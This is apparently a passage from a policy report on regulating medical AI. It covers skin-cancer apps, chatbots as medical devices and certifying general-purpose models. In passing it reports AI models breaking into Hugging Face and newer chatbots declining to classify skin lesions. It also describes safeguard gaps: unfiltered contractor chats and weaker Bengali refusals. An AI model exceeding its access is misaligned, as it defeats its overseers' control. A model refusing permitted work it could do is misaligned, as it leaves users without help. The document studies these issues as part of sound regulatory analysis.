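Philosophers have long asked when an object whose parts change is still the same object. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies this question to the AI Act. In one example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more seriously ill older patients. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and changes how the system explains its answers. Accuracy stays stable. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

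Under Ferrario's criterion, a system remains the same if its function, its set of commitments (on accuracy, fairness and explanation, for example) and the level at which it meets them do not change. By this criterion, the hospital has a new system unless the original documents provided for the changes.

The function and the commitments correspond fairly well to the Act's definition of substantial modification. The definition omits the level, as Ferrario points out, and the level matters most for a mole checker. Suppose the code stays fixed but the users change, and the app starts to miss more cancers. By Ferrario's criterion, it is no longer the system that was assessed, but the Act does not count this as a substantial modification because nobody has changed the system itself.

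The criterion would be hard to use as a legal rule. Under a strict reading, almost every worthwhile update would create a new system, because updates are meant to raise the level. Ferrario also measures the level with a single function that combines all the commitments, so the score can stay the same when results improve on light skin and worsen on dark skin. The paper is a conceptual analysis and offers no tested procedure, but its recommendation that providers state the intended purpose precisely enough to test would help an assessor immediately.

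### When only the users change

Both SkinVision's software and its users have changed. De Carvalho's paper reports that 31% of users who had given their age by September 2018 were under 30 and 7% were 60 or older. The insurer CZ then offered the app to its members, and those who used it had a mean age of 48. Older people have more cancers and more sun-damaged skin, so the same version could perform differently among them. But an insurer's offer does not trigger a new assessment, because it changes neither the code nor the stated purpose. An offer to people in Martinique or Réunion, where EU law applies and many more people have dark skin, would not trigger one either.

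This is defensible because a manufacturer often doesn't know who its customers are, and no product could stay on sale if every new group of buyers required another certificate. The intended purpose already names the users, so an assessor should have asked for evidence on all of them before sale. If the assessor didn't ask, or there was no assessor, monitoring is the only remaining safeguard.

The MDR requires manufacturers of devices in every class to collect and review data on their products in use and to report serious incidents. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do much the same, so that they can check whether a system still complies. The Commission's proposal would require fewer safety reports and allow 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. The extra 15 days hardly matter for a mole checker, because a missed melanoma can take many months to be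 discovered, if it ever is.

### Why missed cancers rarely come to light

Suppose an app rates a melanoma as "low risk" and the user stops worrying about it. A year later, a doctor who may never have heard of the app removes the mole, and a laboratory finds the cancer. The company will learn of its mistake only if the user remembers the rating, suspects that it caused the delay and reports it.

Dermatologists quoted in *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population* expected false reassurance to make patients wait longer before seeing a doctor. One said the biggest problem was that nobody examines the rest of the skin. A cancer found later may therefore be on a spot the user never photographed, and the user may not be sure which spot it was.

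Even a clear report of a missed cancer may not count as evidence of a fault. An app with a stated sensitivity of 87% is expected to miss about one cancer in eight. A single miss is consistent with that figure, so only the rate of misses can show that something is wrong.

Complaints are particularly bad at revealing a problem in a small group. Suppose an app has 1,000 users with skin cancer, 950 with light skin and 50 with dark skin, and it misses 15% of the cancers on light skin and 70% of those on dark skin. It misses about 143 cancers on light skin and 35 on dark skin. If one in 50 of the people with missed cancers complains, the company hears from about three users with light skin and perhaps one with dark skin. From these complaints, the company could conclude that light skin is the bigger problem, although the app is far worse on dark skin.

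SkinVision's own follow-up also made it more likely to learn of cancers the app had already flagged. According to De Carvalho's paper, customer support contacted users with a high-risk rating and sometimes sent several messages urging them to see a doctor. Users with a low-risk rating received only a reminder to check their skin regularly. Of about 636,000 people who had used the app for an assessment, 3,806 had told the company about a skin cancer diagnosis and 338 had shared a laboratory report.

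The company used the confirmed cases to train and test its algorithm. If most of these cases came from lesions the app had flagged, they included few of the cancers it had missed, and retraining on them would do little to correct those mistakes. From 2016, dermatologists also reviewed the photographs and must have caught some errors. But they worked only from the pictures, and dermatologists doing the same in the Stanford study missed more than half of the cancers on dark skin.

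Even with better follow-up, the company couldn't have compared many groups of users, because 44% had not given their age and more than 70% had not given their sex. The published table of user characteristics does not include skin type.

Researchers rarely describe this kind of monitoring either. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications on bias in medical AI, of which seven described checks for unequal performance after release. This probably understates how often products are checked, because the review included methodological papers and tests on public image collections, which involved no product to monitor.

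Some apps disappear before anyone can examine their record. Of seven apps that claimed to analyse photographs for skin cancer, four had gone from the app stores by December 2018. They were last updated between February 2015 and January 2017. De Carvalho's paper doesn't give the reasons; the apps may have failed commercially, or a store may have removed them. Someone who relied on one of them in 2016 and was diagnosed with melanoma in 2018 might have had nobody to report it to.

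### Data that would reveal the failures

To find out whether an app misses more cancers in one group of people than in another, researchers would need to link its ratings to later diagnoses, but different organisations hold the ratings and the diagnoses.

| Information | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|
| Photograph, rating, app version and phone | The app company |
| Diagnosis and type of cancer | Pathology laboratories and cancer registries |
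| Stage at diagnosis | Hospitals and cancer registries |
| Visits, operations and costs | Health insurers |
| Skin type | Often nobody, though dermatologists can estimate it from the photograph |

Privacy rules make it difficult for a company to obtain its users' diagnoses, according to de Carvalho's paper. But in the Dutch insurance study, a trusted third party linked the insurer's claims to the app's records under pseudonyms, so Smak Gregoor and colleagues could analyse both without names. They found that 331 of the 11,919 users with only low-risk ratings had a claim for skin cancer that year.

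Those 331 people would be a good place to start looking for missed cancers. The claims didn't show the type or stage of cancer, or whether the user had photographed the spot in question. Linking them to a cancer registry and pathology reports could supply the type, stage and part of the body. Someone would then have to compare each report with the stored photographs and estimate skin type from the photographs.

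The other method is to invite a sample of users with low-risk ratings to see a dermatologist. This avoids waiting for missed cancers to become apparent, but it takes many appointments. If 0.3% of lesions are melanomas and the app has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, about one in 2,200 cleared lesions is a melanoma, so researchers would have to re-examine around 22,000 to find ten. They could learn more by oversampling people with dark skin and people whose scores were just below the threshold, then weighting the results to match all users. A smaller study could recruit people who are already seeing a doctor. The Dutch pilot *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* enrolled patients who had contacted their family doctor about a suspicious lesion, partly to count the app's false negatives.

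Outcomes are much easier to collect when an AI product is part of ordinary care. Skin Analytics reports in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* that it obtained a diagnosis for 77.5% of the 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed in British clinics over two years. A dermatologist reviewed every lesion in the study, including those that DERM had cleared. The company's poster breaks down sensitivity by type of cancer but not by skin type, so even this much better record doesn't show how sensitive DERM is on dark skin.

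A company can look for some warning signs without any diagnoses, such as a change in the share of photographs that its app flags or can't assess. Alluhaibi cites evidence that such changes may appear before outcome data show a decline. SkinVision failed to rate about 2% of photographs on average in 2018, but 4.8% of those from CZ's members in 2019. The two sources may have counted failures differently, but an increase of that size is a reason to check whether the new users have different phones or different skin.

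A notified body could build this into the certificate by requiring new evidence once the estimated share of users with skin types V and VI exceeds, say, twice their share in the test data. A change in who uses the app would then trigger a reassessment, much as a change to the algorithm does now.

### The American cases against MelApp and Mole Detective

The best-documented enforcement against mole checkers challenged their marketers' claims and did not depend on finding a missed cancer. In February 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced cases against the marketers of MelApp, sold for $1.99 since 2011, and Mole Detective, sold for up to $4.99 since 2012. Users photographed a mole and entered some information about it, and the apps rated the melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the marketers had deceptively claimed, without adequate evidence, that the apps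 could assess this risk accurately and at an early stage. It also objected to MelApp's claim that science had proven its accuracy.

The FTC's final order required Health Discovery Corporation, which sold MelApp, to pay $17,963. Mole Detective's developer and her company settled for $3,930. A British company, L Health, took over the app's marketing in August 2012 and lost the case by default in May 2015. Its owner, Avrom Lasarow, later agreed to a judgment of $58,623, which the FTC suspended because he couldn't pay.

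The settlements barred the two original sellers from claiming that any device detects melanoma unless they had reliable evidence from clinical tests on people. These bans mattered more than the money, but they bound only the defendants and came late. According to The Hill's *Detecting melanoma?*, neither app was in Apple's store when the commission announced the cases.

Both apps had been on sale for years without FDA approval. The commission could act under advertising law because a company needs adequate evidence before it makes a health claim. It only had to compare the advertisements with the evidence behind them, not show how many melanomas the apps had missed or find anyone they had harmed. This is a great advantage when a product's failures seldom come to light.

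The evidence a company needs depends on what it claims, and the commissioners disagreed about what these advertisements had claimed. The majority thought consumers would expect the apps to be as accurate as a dermatologist. Ohlhausen (2015), *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, replied that the advertisements had never promised this accuracy and had encouraged regular visits to dermatologists. She feared that demanding too much evidence would discourage useful health apps. But she agreed that the companies had no evidence even for the weaker claim that the apps were better than users checking their own moles against a standard list of warning signs.

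The majority answered that a company whose app was right 60% of the time could advertise 60% accuracy. That is a weak safeguard for a mole checker, because even a company whose program calls every lesion harmless could truthfully advertise high accuracy. Accuracy measures therefore need as much care in advertising law as in conformity assessment. Advertising law also does little about a company that makes modest claims and says nothing about dark skin.

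European authorities have a comparable power under device law. They can ask the maker of a class I app for its technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation, and act if the evidence is missing. They don't need to wait for a patient's complaint or, as in Hamburg, a competitor's lawsuit. An authority could ask every company selling a self-declared mole checker for the app's sensitivity on each skin type and the number of cancers each figure is based on.

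## General-purpose chatbots used as health advisers

Anyone can photograph a mole, send the picture to a chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask whether it is dangerous. For that person, the chatbot serves the same purpose as SkinVision's app. SkinVision has had to have its app assessed by a notified body, but OpenAI can let ChatGPT answer the same question without any conformity assessment because it doesn't present ChatGPT as a product for checking moles.

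### Why a general chatbot is not a medical device

A chatbot processes the photograph together with the user's words and generates a written reply instead of the score a skin app produces. The reply may include a description of the mole, a question about whether it has changed and a suggestion to see a doctor. Nobody has weighed missed cancers against false alarms to set a threshold for the chatbot's warnings about moles. Researchers must decide which replies count as a warning before they can measure a chatbot's sensitivity.

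Under the MDR, a product's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device, and its risk matters only if it is one. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant for writing, programming and other tasks. If the company states no medical purpose, ChatGPT is not a medical device, however much harm a wrong answer could do. It then has no risk class, Rule 11 doesn't apply, and it needs no clinical evaluation. A user who asks about a mole doesn't change this because, as in the BioSemi case, the purpose that counts is the manufacturer's. Such a chatbot also isn't high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and the Act's separate duties for model providers don't include a clinical evaluation.

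The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), states in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if it serves only general purposes and its developer makes no medical claims for it. The guidance says a model that someone develops, adapts or directs towards medical purposes probably is one.

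### What would make it a device

| What the company does | Likely status in the EU and Britain | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a general chatbot without medical claims | Not a device | Open to argument, but the FDA has shown no wish to act |
| Advertises that the chatbot can spot skin cancer | Device | Device |
| Adds a health feature "not intended for diagnosis" | Depends on its other claims | Disputed |
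| Builds a mole checker on another company's model | Device, with the builder as manufacturer | Device, with the builder as manufacturer |

Advertising is the simplest way for a chatbot to become a medical device. A promise to spot melanoma would give it a medical purpose, even if the terms of use disclaimed one. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, guidance on software that records and summarises consultations, adds that warnings are the weakest way to reduce a risk and that manufacturers should first try to prevent foreseeable misuse through design. This would be good advice for chatbots too, but device law imposes it only on products that are already devices.

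A developer can also sell a mole checker under its own brand that sends users' photographs to a general model and shows them the replies. The developer is then the manufacturer and has to classify the app like any other. The FDA divides responsibility in the same way. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, but the underlying model doesn't need its own evaluation. The developer is therefore responsible for a model that it did not train and that its supplier may update at any time. The FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts. It also suggested that model companies could voluntarily file information about their models for manufacturers to cite in their applications.

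### The American dispute over intended use

American law also defines a device by its intended use, but the FDA may infer that use from more than the company's own statements. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, says the FDA may also consider a product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about how customers use it. It argues that OpenAI knows people will ask ChatGPT's health feature for a diagnosis, and that if the company doesn't build in restrictions to prevent this, their absence is part of the design and shows what the product is for.

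Taken literally, this argument would make any search engine that returns pictures of melanomas a medical device, since its owner also knows why people look for them. The centre's better argument is that a chatbot, unlike a medical website, tailors its answer to one person's symptoms and records, so the person is more likely to treat it as a judgment on their own case.

The exemptions that Congress created in 2016 fit a chatbot that judges moles no better than they fit a mole checker. A company like OpenAI therefore depends on its chatbot having no medical purpose and on the FDA's willingness to leave it alone. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, expressed strong willingness to do so in January 2026. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quotes him as saying of products that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun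 that lion". He also said that the agency would guard against major safety concerns.

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 proposes to judge the risk of generative AI by how far the software directs the user or acts by itself, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. On that scale, telling someone that a mole needs no attention would presumably be more serious than explaining what a melanoma is. But the scale is for products that are already devices, and Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which chatbot functions count as devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on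 the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

Britain may move sooner. In September 2026 a national commission on AI in healthcare recommended introducing new tools in stages, monitoring them continuously and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers (MLex, 2026, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*). The government has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Stronger powers would matter most if the MHRA disputed a company's claim that its chatbot had no medical purpose.

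### Health in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and tested it with a limited group. On 23 July it began offering a revised version, Health in ChatGPT, to adults across the United States. Users can connect their medical records and data from Apple's health app, which the chatbot uses in its answers. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot can compare a new test result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment and suggest questions for the next one. The company also promotes its models' ability to recognise when someone may need professional care.

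OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described the feature in January as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That statement might not be enough to keep it from being regulated as a medical device in the EU. The MDR counts monitoring a disease as a medical purpose, and comparing a patient's test results over time looks a lot like monitoring. A European authority could also treat the company's statements about urgent care as medical claims. OpenAI has not yet tested this, because early access excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, according to its *What is ChatGPT Health?*. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that the company first had to complete additional compliance measures.

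People in those countries can still ask the ordinary ChatGPT about a mole, though device law may have kept them from connecting their medical records to it. In the early American test, people who had the separate health space still held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, so a boundary around a health feature would leave out most such conversations. OpenAI responded by letting users draw on their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT, which makes it even harder to say where a health product begins.

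Microsoft has said that its general Copilot products answer 50 million consumer health questions a day, according to Digital Health Insights. Amazon has launched a platform, Health AI, which the Petrie-Flom Center treats as a different case because Amazon ties it to a regulated care provider.

OpenAI has published more evidence than most makers of skin apps, though little of it concerns moles. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. Other physicians then compared these answers with the models'. Over 3,500 reviewed responses, they rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model released in May, above both the physicians and older models. They also found that it missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed.

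This is good evidence that the model writes better answers than a physician does when both see only the conversation. It doesn't show what happens to people who follow the advice, and OpenAI ran the comparison itself. The company also reports that the share of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, without giving the share itself. If it fell from 1% to 0.29%, for example, 2.9 million of every billion health responses would still contain a possible error. Neither announcement gives accuracy figures for skin photographs, or any results by skin tone.

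### Tests on photographs of skin lesions

In March 2026, Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 the same 100 close-up photographs of skin lesions from a public archive (*From ABCD to AI*, 2026). Laboratories had confirmed that 50 of the lesions were malignant and 50 benign. Each model had to classify every lesion as malignant or benign and give its level of confidence.

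| Model | Cancers flagged (of 50) | Harmless lesions flagged (of 50) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 | 9 | 48% | 82% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 | 24 | 3 | 48% | 94% | 0.80 |
| Grok 4 | 26 | 9 | 52% | 82% | 0.78 |

Each model missed about half of the 50 cancers, and all three missed the same 20. With only 50 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 48% is compatible with a true figure from about 35% to 62%, so the models may differ, but even the top of that range is poor for a mole checker. The AUCs are better, and suggest that the models could tell many of the cancers from the harmless lesions but answered "benign" too readily. A company developing a skin app would notice this and lower the threshold, whereas in a general chatbot the balance between missed cancers and false alarms is a by-product of training.

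The models' stated confidence also gave little warning of their mistakes. Gemini 3's averaged 86% when it was right and 85% when it called a cancer benign. GPT-5's and Grok 4's were about eight percentage points lower when they were wrong than when they were right.

Some features of the test probably made the models look better than they would at home. The team picked photographs with good focus and lighting, and the models may have seen pictures from the public archive during training. But the models were also at a disadvantage because they had only the picture, while a chatbot used at home can ask whether a mole has grown or bled. A questionnaire clearly improved SkinVision's results in the Eindhoven study, so a conversation could meaningfully improve the chatbots' results too.

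All three models now have successors, and the results may not hold for them. The team wanted to test several newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these consistently declined to classify the lesions. Andrei and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies know how weak their models are at the task. It could equally be legal caution, because a flat verdict of "benign" can make a chatbot look like a diagnostic device. Someone who asks a newer model may get a description and a recommendation to see a doctor, and the study didn't measure responses of this kind.

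The study does not break down its results by skin tone. Shah and Agarwal's small test did, but it used GPT-4o, which has long been superseded. That model flagged nine of 17 cancers in both the lightest and the darkest skin-type groups.

### Tests of how soon someone should seek care

A chatbot can be useful without naming the disease if it sends the right people to a doctor in time. Published results on how well chatbots do this differ widely. An early version of ChatGPT Health, tested on 60 scenarios, failed to recognise the urgency of about 52% of the emergencies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI's head of health products, Ashley Alexander, told reporters in July that the latest GPT-5 models recommended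 emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoided recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time.

The models may have improved a lot between the two tests. The scenarios also differed, and the standard for a correct answer may have too. OpenAI's figures come from its own evaluations, and a few hard scenarios can considerably change the result of a 60-scenario test. Outsiders could resolve the disagreement by running the current models on the earlier 60 scenarios.

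Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week has an emergency. Even if the chatbot judged 99% of both emergencies and non-emergencies correctly, it would miss 3,000 emergencies and send 297,000 to emergency care. It would also send about three million other people there needlessly, so only one in 11 of its emergency referrals would be right. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but the example shows the same effect that makes most of a mole checker's warnings false when cancer is rare.

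Both figures measure the wrong thing for moles, because someone with a possible melanoma should see a doctor within days or weeks but seldom needs an emergency department. If a chatbot told this person to forget about the mole, the test would count the answer as correct because it avoided an unnecessary emergency referral. A useful test would have to include cases where the right advice is to make an ordinary appointment soon.

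Most of these tests also leave out the user. Digital Health Insights describes research in which chatbots were good at identifying conditions and suggesting what to do, but people struggled to make sense of the answers. Part of the problem was user error. Someone worried about a mole, for example, decides which spot to photograph and may not mention that it bled last week because they don't know that it matters. If the chatbot lists four harmless explanations and one serious one, a frightened person may remember the serious one and a busy person the harmless ones. Tests in which a researcher uploads a clean image and records a one-word answer don't capture these problems.

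### Microsoft's results on simulated cases

The strongest recent results come from a study of MAI-DxO that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate possible diagnoses and settle on one. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026), says that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% of them right.

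The physicians in the comparison worked alone on cases that a hospital would normally give to specialists or a team, so the result doesn't show that Microsoft's system beats the doctors who would handle those cases in practice. The result is still impressive. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, not only from Microsoft's arrangement of agents, and that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

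The same model, GPT-5, missed 26 of the 50 cancers in the photographs. The two results are compatible because the tasks have little in common. In the simulation, the system could ask for more facts and test results, and it got them from a case record that doctors had already put in order. A person with a phone can't order a biopsy, which would settle the question, and may give vague or mistaken answers.

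The hard cases also all involved people ill enough for doctors to write about. Most people who photograph a mole are healthy, and a mole checker has to reassure them without reassuring the few who have cancer. High accuracy on difficult diseases doesn't show that it can do this. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which will provide more evidence, although those patients will already be in a hospital.

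### Whether chatbots should count as devices

The case against regulating chatbots as devices is that many people would have worse help without them. Alexander told reporters that not everyone has access to good care in time, and that the average American appointment lasts less than 15 minutes. People were looking up their symptoms online long before ChatGPT, and the physicians' ratings suggest that its answers are better than what many would find. If OpenAI needed a clinical evaluation for every disease a user might mention, it would probably stop answering health questions, and people without a doctor would lose the most. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, and argues that software outside the legal definition of a device should stay outside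 it. The Chamber's members include companies that make these models, but its warning may still be right.

However, the present rules favour companies that say little about what their product is for. A small firm that openly tells users its app checks moles has to collect cancer cases for its studies, assemble a file and wait for a notified body to assess it. A much larger firm can answer the same question for far more people, with no accuracy figures for moles, as long as it keeps its product's stated purpose general. The access argument is meant to help people with little money, but the Petrie-Flom Center says they have a strong reason to accept a false all-clear, because it saves them the cost of a visit.

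In July, a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his care for a blood clot in the lung. He also asked the court to stop ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) notes that such lawsuits concern earlier versions of ChatGPT. A lawsuit can compensate one person, but only after the harm and only if the user knows the chatbot was at fault, which is hard to establish for a missed melanoma.

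As with the skin apps, a chatbot's value depends largely on whether people use it instead of seeing a doctor or instead of guessing. A chatbot with a sensitivity of only 50% could still find some cancers among people who would never have gone to a doctor. But many patients in the Dutch pilot study said they would not see a doctor after a low-risk rating, and people may well react the same way to a fluent chatbot, which a randomised trial could test.

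The access argument is convincing when a chatbot explains a laboratory report or helps someone prepare for an appointment, where a doctor remains involved, but much weaker when it tells someone that a particular mole is harmless. A regulator could therefore demand evidence only for verdicts of that kind, rather than for the whole chatbot. American law would allow this on the Petrie-Flom Center's reading, since one medical function can be enough to bring a product under the FDA. It also looks technically feasible, because the newer models that declined to classify the lesions in March must have had some way of detecting the request.

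A chatbot that refuses to assess a mole is not much help to a person who can't get an appointment. If a company's model became good at judging moles, the rules ought to encourage the company to prove it and let the model answer. They now discourage this, because publishing the model's sensitivity for melanoma would be about the clearest evidence that it has a medical purpose.

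## What carries over to certifying general-purpose models

A regulator could try to treat skin apps and chatbots alike by certifying the general-purpose model itself, before anyone builds it into a product. As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States requires a model to be certified before release, although regulators, outside evaluators and the companies that build them all examine models.

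### How general-purpose models are assessed in December 2026

The AI Act regulates a model separately from the products that use it. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the two companies have different duties, as Nannini and colleagues explain. Conformity assessment and the CE mark are part of the rules for high-risk products, so they are required for the recruitment tool but not for the model.

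Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or the European Commission designates it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet these duties.

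The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers resemble market surveillance more than a notified body's review, because no review takes place until the Commission decides to start one.

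The Commission may not find out about a problem with a model in time. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. One lets firms that build on a model, such as the maker of a mole checker, complain if they think its provider has documented it badly.

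Some companies publish their own safety reports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues claim by claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the chance of catastrophe is low, and it includes models it has not released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page document, Mowshowitz praises the company for disclosing alarming things it could have kept to itself. Most makers of class I devices never publish anything comparable. But Anthropic still chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and judges whether that evidence is good enough.

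Outside evaluators can check some of this, on terms they negotiate with the company. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, did three projects with Anthropic within a few months, on quite different terms. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to act dangerously against the company's wishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the longest of the three projects.

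| Subject | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could edit the summary, with METR approving the final text |
| Misalignment risk | The company's internal report only | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
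| The pace of the company's AI research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and redacted a lot |

A notified body can refuse a certificate if a manufacturer withholds evidence, whereas METR can only decline the work or report what it did not see.

The United States may go further than the EU. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to conformity assessment, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards.

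If any of these proposals became law, officials would have to decide what to test and what an approval covers. They could learn something about both from the skin apps.

### Stated purpose

A company could reduce scrutiny of its mole checker by describing the app more modestly. A model's provider could do the same if the stated purpose determined which tests the model had to pass. The provider might write "general help with text, not for medical or hiring decisions", test the model on summarising emails, and keep selling access to firms that screen job applicants.

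Ferrario's call for testable statements of purpose also applies to generative systems. An assessor can test the statement "Ranks German-language applications for office jobs, for a recruiter to review" by collecting such applications and comparing the ranking with recruiters' decisions. A statement such as "Supports hiring" is too vague to test.

The EU has avoided part of this problem by basing its extra duties for the most advanced models on the amount of computing used in training or on a Commission decision, neither of which developers can change by rewording their marketing. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to many ordinary harms. A small model that only assesses moles falls far below the computing threshold and could still miss melanomas.

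A provider may also declare a narrow purpose in good faith. If it has tested its model only in German and the software declines requests in other languages, it deserves an easier assessment than a provider whose model accepts requests in any language. An assessor should therefore give credit for a restriction only if the software enforces it.

### Averages

Suppose a provider tests whether its model refuses dangerous requests, using 950 in English and 50 in Bengali. The model refuses 98% of the English requests and 60% of the Bengali ones. The provider can truthfully report that the model refuses 96% of requests overall. If the test contains no Bengali, the reported figure is 98%, and nobody learns that 40% of the Bengali requests would get past the safeguard.

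An average score can also hide differences between uses. GPT-5 did very well on written medical cases as part of Microsoft's system, but missed about half the cancers in a set of photographs. A single "health" score combining these results would not accurately describe performance on either task.

Providers of general-purpose models have less excuse for such gaps in their test data than makers of skin apps, because the missing data is easier to produce. A translator can put 500 dangerous requests into Bengali within days, while cancers on dark skin are rare and each one needs a laboratory result to confirm it.

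Deciding which groups to test is harder. Nannini and colleagues list nine kinds of AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Testing each kind in the EU's 24 official languages gives 216 combinations. Measuring an 80% success rate to within ten percentage points takes 62 cases per combination, or 13,392 in total. Software can quickly mark cases that have a definite right answer, but if every case needs ten minutes of an expert's time, the marking takes 2,232 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A large AI company could afford that, but the test would still leave out age, dialect and profession.

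### Version and configuration

A sensitivity figure for SkinVision means little without the app's version number. A test result for a general-purpose model also needs a description of the safeguards in use, because the same model can run with different safeguards in different places.

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. An assessor who tested the public product during those eleven months could have found the filters working and certified "Claude" as protected, even though the 133 million contractor chats were not. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August risk report.

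It can also be unclear whether two configurations count as the same system. In an example from Ferrario, a vendor offers face-recognition systems to two airports. The systems use the same underlying models and have passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities consider them the same product for border control, and the vendor disagrees. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no criterion of its own for settling this and mostly leaves it to other rules. A firm that builds on a certified model faces the same question when it wants to rely on test results from another firm's product.

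A skin app has one threshold, which the company sets, but a general-purpose model's customers write their own instructions and connect their own tools, so no certificate could list every configuration. The certificate could instead set limits, such as requiring that certain filters always run and that the model cannot make payments. Certificates would also be out of date when issued if an assessment took three months and the provider replaced the model after two.

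### Changes in who uses the model

When the insurer CZ offered SkinVision to its members, the app got older users and nobody had to reassess it. A general-purpose model can gain a new group of users faster, because one large customer may introduce it to a new country or profession in a week, without any change to the model.

The provider of a general-purpose model has a good chance of noticing when the way people use it changes. SkinVision didn't know the age of many of its users, but a company that runs a chatbot receives every request and can count languages and topics, within the limits of privacy law. The trigger for a new review has to be something measurable and fairly rare, such as a language's share of requests doubling or customers connecting the model to a new kind of action. The mix of requests changes daily, so requiring a review after every change would mean constant reviews.

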